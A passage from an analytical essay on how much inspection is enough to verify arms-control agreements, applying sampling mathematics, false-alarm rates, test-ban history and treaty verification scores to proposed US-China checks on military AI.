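If a share p of the host's records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a fraction p of the records is false, each check misses with probability 1 − p, and all k checks miss with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1%, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, which is the figure Cankaya and colleagues quote for their network gateway. The total number of records hardly matters, because even ten million records would include 10,000 false ones, and the inspector needs to find only one.

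The laboratory's computers are a harder case. If one of the 1,000 still runs the faulty version, the false share is again 0.1%, but there is only one computer to find. Inspecting k computers finds it with probability k/1,000, so 95% confidence takes 950 inspections.

| Computers still running the faulty version, out of 1,000 | Inspections needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
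| 1 | 950 |

Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating but can easily miss a single exception. That may be acceptable for a commercial service, where one false record does little harm, but one altered missile battery could start a war. Repeating the inspections improves the chance of catching a single exception, but slowly. If the inspectors examined a new sample of 100 computers each year, they would need 29 years to reach 95% confidence of catching it. They would also never select a computer that the laboratory had left off its list.

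The 95% confidence level is a choice. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, calculated how many inspections it would take to catch at least one violation in North Korea. It set its threshold at 90% and admitted that the choice was "quite arbitrary". If a host misreports 0.1% of its records, an inspector needs 2,302 checks for 90% confidence and 4,603 for 99%, so the stricter standard doubles the access required.

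### When honest hosts fail

These figures assume that a check never goes wrong. If 1% of honest records fail, an honest host that undergoes 3,200 checks will face about 32 false alarms and has practically no chance of passing every check. A host that misreports 0.1% of its records would produce about 35 alarms, about three of them genuine. An honest host's total typically varies by five or six from one set of checks to the next, so the inspector could not tell the two hosts apart by counting alarms and would have to investigate each alarm. To give an honest host a 95% chance of passing every check, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 62,000.

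Rounding differences between the two countries' chips make such a low rate difficult to reach unless the inspector tolerates some mismatch. If the inspector loosens the tolerance so far that a check catches only half of the false records, the chance of exposing the host in 3,200 checks falls from 96% to 80%. Doubling the number of checks restores the 96% but also doubles the false alarms. Repeating each failed check on the host's own type of chip would be better.

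*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured false alarms in another kind of check, which tries to identify a chip's declared work from the electric current it draws. While the chip was generating text, the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of the time windows on the test days. At that rate, 3,200 windows would produce about 19 false alarms. While the chip was idle, the check flagged 0.1% of the windows on one day and 9% on the next, so negotiators who relied on the first day's rate would have underestimated the second day's by a factor of 90. All five false alarms during text generation came from the first window of a run. An inspector could ignore those windows, but the host might then use them to hide something.

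In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system can deter more violations and raise fewer false alarms, although American officials wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence. For example, suppose one test always gives a pass or fail, catches half of all cheats and wrongly fails 1% of honest hosts. A second test catches 60% of cheats and wrongly fails only 0.1% of honest hosts, but gives an unclear result a tenth of the time. The second test is better on both measures, provided the parties have agreed what to do about an unclear result.

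### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over the number of inspections concerned a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20. Moscow withdrew its proposal in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, while Moscow would accept two or three.

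Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from its official history of the period, explains that Khrushchev thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes. The misunderstanding arose from two informal conversations without an interpreter. American and Chinese officials who discuss AI informally could make the same mistake.

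Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from seismology. At the time, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that the difference between them could not have "a qualitative significance" for either country. The table tests that claim using the 1958 estimates of 100 doubtful events a year (American) and 20 (Soviet). It assumes inspectors chose events at random. In practice they would have gone to the most suspicious ones, so their chances of catching a secret test would have been better.

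| Doubtful events in a year | Secret tests among them | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |

The Crimson was right about a single test among 100 events, which three or seven inspections would almost certainly miss. With five tests among 20 events, three inspections would miss them all 40% of the time, and seven would do so only 8% of the time. The importance of the four extra inspections therefore depended on how many tests a cheat would need and how many tremors remained unexplained, and both governments had to guess these numbers.

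The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused any inspections, and the treaty signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

### Which violations matter

Two decades later the American negotiator Paul Nitze offered a general standard, that verification was "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* applied much the same test to the INF Treaty. Secretary of State James Baker later added that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations, according to *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009).

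Ford points out that how much checking is enough depends on the stakes. If China has 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secretly making material for 30 more would not entirely upset the balance, but in a country that has none, material for one or two would matter a great deal. By the same reasoning, two rivals might tolerate one altered launcher among 1,000 that carry conventional missiles, but not among 1,000 that carry nuclear ones.

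Detecting a violation "in time to respond" is harder with software. A state needs months or years to build a secret missile force, so an annual inspection may catch it before it is finished. But a host can alter a battery's software in minutes, and the same inspection might find the change long after the host had used it. This is a reason to check features that take time to rebuild, such as a firing unit's need for two physical keys to launch.

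People who agree on the standard can still disagree about a treaty. In the 2010 Senate debate on New START, one senator argued that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, because inspections would reach at most 3% of the Russian force (GovInfo). That July General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators he agreed that Russian cheating would be of little consequence (The Washington Times, 2010). The senator was judging whether inspectors would find a violation, while Chilton was judging whether a missed violation would matter. The Moscow Times' *Close the Verification Gap* defended the treaty on a third measure, the number of inspections per site, since New START's 18 inspections a year had to cover 35 Russian sites, while the original START's 28 had to cover 70.

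The preface to a 1985 book by Allan Krass for SIPRI notes that people who argue about verification are often really arguing about whether to have arms control in the first place. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that governments in the test-ban talks agreed on verification when the most important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought workable checks would not burden them too much. Players who did not want a treaty exploited the real difficulties of verification to block it. The history runs up to the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if inspectors could verify it satisfactorily, so verification cannot have been the main obstacle for that administration.

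Verifying a nuclear test ban was difficult, but Daley describes how opponents also emphasised the assumptions that made it look easiest to muffle an explosion in a cavern. Opponents of a shared check on military AI could do the same with rounding differences between chips. A joint calibration would leave them less room to exaggerate. Gallagher similarly recommends that the parties make more verification decisions jointly.

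### Access that reassures also exposes

A host that is complying can still have good reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Sometimes the evidence is itself secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a state has to reveal where its bases are to show that a weapon is not at any of them.

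In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the model's discount on later gains, this means

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the host's cheating succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the host can lose if the agreement ends, G is its gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, monitoring has to detect at least 63% of attempts. If the host can work faster and only λ changes, rising to 0.25, monitoring has to detect at least 87%. Software that a host can alter quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

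The second requirement is that the inspector's government must not learn so much from the access that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. This sets an upper limit on monitoring. If the host has to be open enough for 63% detection but is safe only up to 50%, there will be no agreement, even though both sides would gain from one.

Iraq's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to an office responsible for both hiding the programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

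The other cases follow the same logic. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see being built, but not aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded it could not accept them at its own factories. Negotiators agreed on much narrower access, with a sensor to check the missiles leaving one factory.

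Coe and Vaynman chose cases that span very different periods and weapons, which makes the pattern more convincing but does not establish how often other motives were decisive. Two of the model's assumptions also fit AI poorly. The first is that a finished weapon immediately becomes known, whereas altered software might stay secret until a war. The second is that monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

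One proposal is to give the access to a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. Both governments would have to trust that body to report cheating and to keep out the other's spies, and the Iraqi experience makes that trust harder to establish.

### Better monitoring, less room to agree

Daley argues that better technology can make agreement harder, even though it may also ease this problem by letting inspectors learn more from less access. Daley gives the example of an agreement to declare large AI training runs, under which a rival could combine routine reports on chip use with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments. The host also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from the inspector's stored data.

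The host therefore releases less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the inspector's country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the host even more cautious.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designers separate the answer about compliance from everything else the equipment could reveal. The host must be able to confirm what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. The network gateway is an attempt at this, since the inspector receives only hashes. Daley also wants engineers to test what leaks over many queries, and what a rival could infer by adding data from elsewhere. For example, five years of attestations from a missile battery would show how quickly the host patches its software, even though a single one might reveal almost nothing.

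Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filterability would work against a state, and that some leakage is unavoidable. The claim that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement also rests on argument, not measurements. Coe and Vaynman give a counterexample in which satellites made the SALT I missile limits of 1972 possible. But satellites needed no cooperation from the country they observed, while checks on military AI require the host to open its machines, so Daley's warning applies more strongly to military AI.

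### What past agreements provided for

In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days analysing Uppsala University's arms control databases. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, provisions for satellites and other national means of monitoring, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access count most.

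| Agreement | Score | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | Collapsed after the United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies | 36.5 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force |
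| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | In force |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Miars and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

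The four highest-scoring agreements have all ended, while the three lowest are still in force. Strict verification evidently does not keep an agreement in force, although states may have demanded strict verification where they were most likely to come into conflict.

The scores are rough. Miars and colleagues chose the weights, and readers who change them in the online tool get a different ranking. The method measures what a treaty provides for, not the chance that inspectors would find a violation. The 14-point gap is based on 31 agreements and two days' work, so it is suggestive at most.

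*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a paper from the same event by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, used a larger set of agreements, 128 made between 1817 and 2021. It sorted them into four levels: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation and no oversight. The largest group, nearly 40%, had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

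The 40% is a share of agreements, although a heading in the article applies it to weapons. The interwar naval treaties, which are part of that 40%, had no provision for inspections, but governments still monitored each other through spies and newspapers. The Shenzhen understanding would belong in the same group, but it would be much harder to learn from spies and newspapers whether an officer had approved a strike.

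### Whether rivals could start now

Specialists disagree about how much two rivals could do before the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. In the meantime, they would give inspectors physical access to count chips and install cameras in data centres. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think hosts could probably get round the chip-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

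This is sound engineering advice for data centres, but it runs into Coe and Vaynman's problem, because an inspector inside a building sees far more than a hash reveals. States are also reluctant to use the access they have. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but that none has used it. Whistleblowers would probably be rarer in a missile unit than in a company, since few people would know about a software change and all of them would be under military discipline.

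Searching for undeclared equipment has limits too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can usually detect a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts. A state that tried to hide such a site might succeed, and they could not rule out hidden sites up to ten times that size. A missile battery's computer would be thousands of times smaller than such a data centre.

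Koopmanschap and Barten's paper classifies the verification and enforcement methods in eight proposals for international AI agreements. It assumes that each country's controls work as intended, and lists as a limitation that it does not model how the United States and China would confirm that the other's controls work. Rivals that wanted a shared check on military AI would have to solve that problem first.

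Confidence-building measures, which Lonergan values as a guard against accidental escalation, don't require governments to decide how much checking is enough, because they are not meant to prove compliance. Miars and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible for AI than deep access to systems. Governments could begin with such measures at once, but they would still have no evidence that a person had approved a particular strike.

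Others doubt that the two countries share an interest in restraint. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and wondered whether China would pause too. According to Baker and colleagues, lawmakers in both countries appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest, and that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have no incentive to join. But states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to another article in War on the Rocks.

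The doubt is most persuasive for limits on AI development, which is what Vance was asked about. A country gives up far less by requiring a person to approve a nuclear launch, and neither government gains if a software fault starts a war. Governments share less interest in requiring human approval for air defence and drone combat, where waiting for a person can lose the fight, and they would probably accept fewer inspections there.
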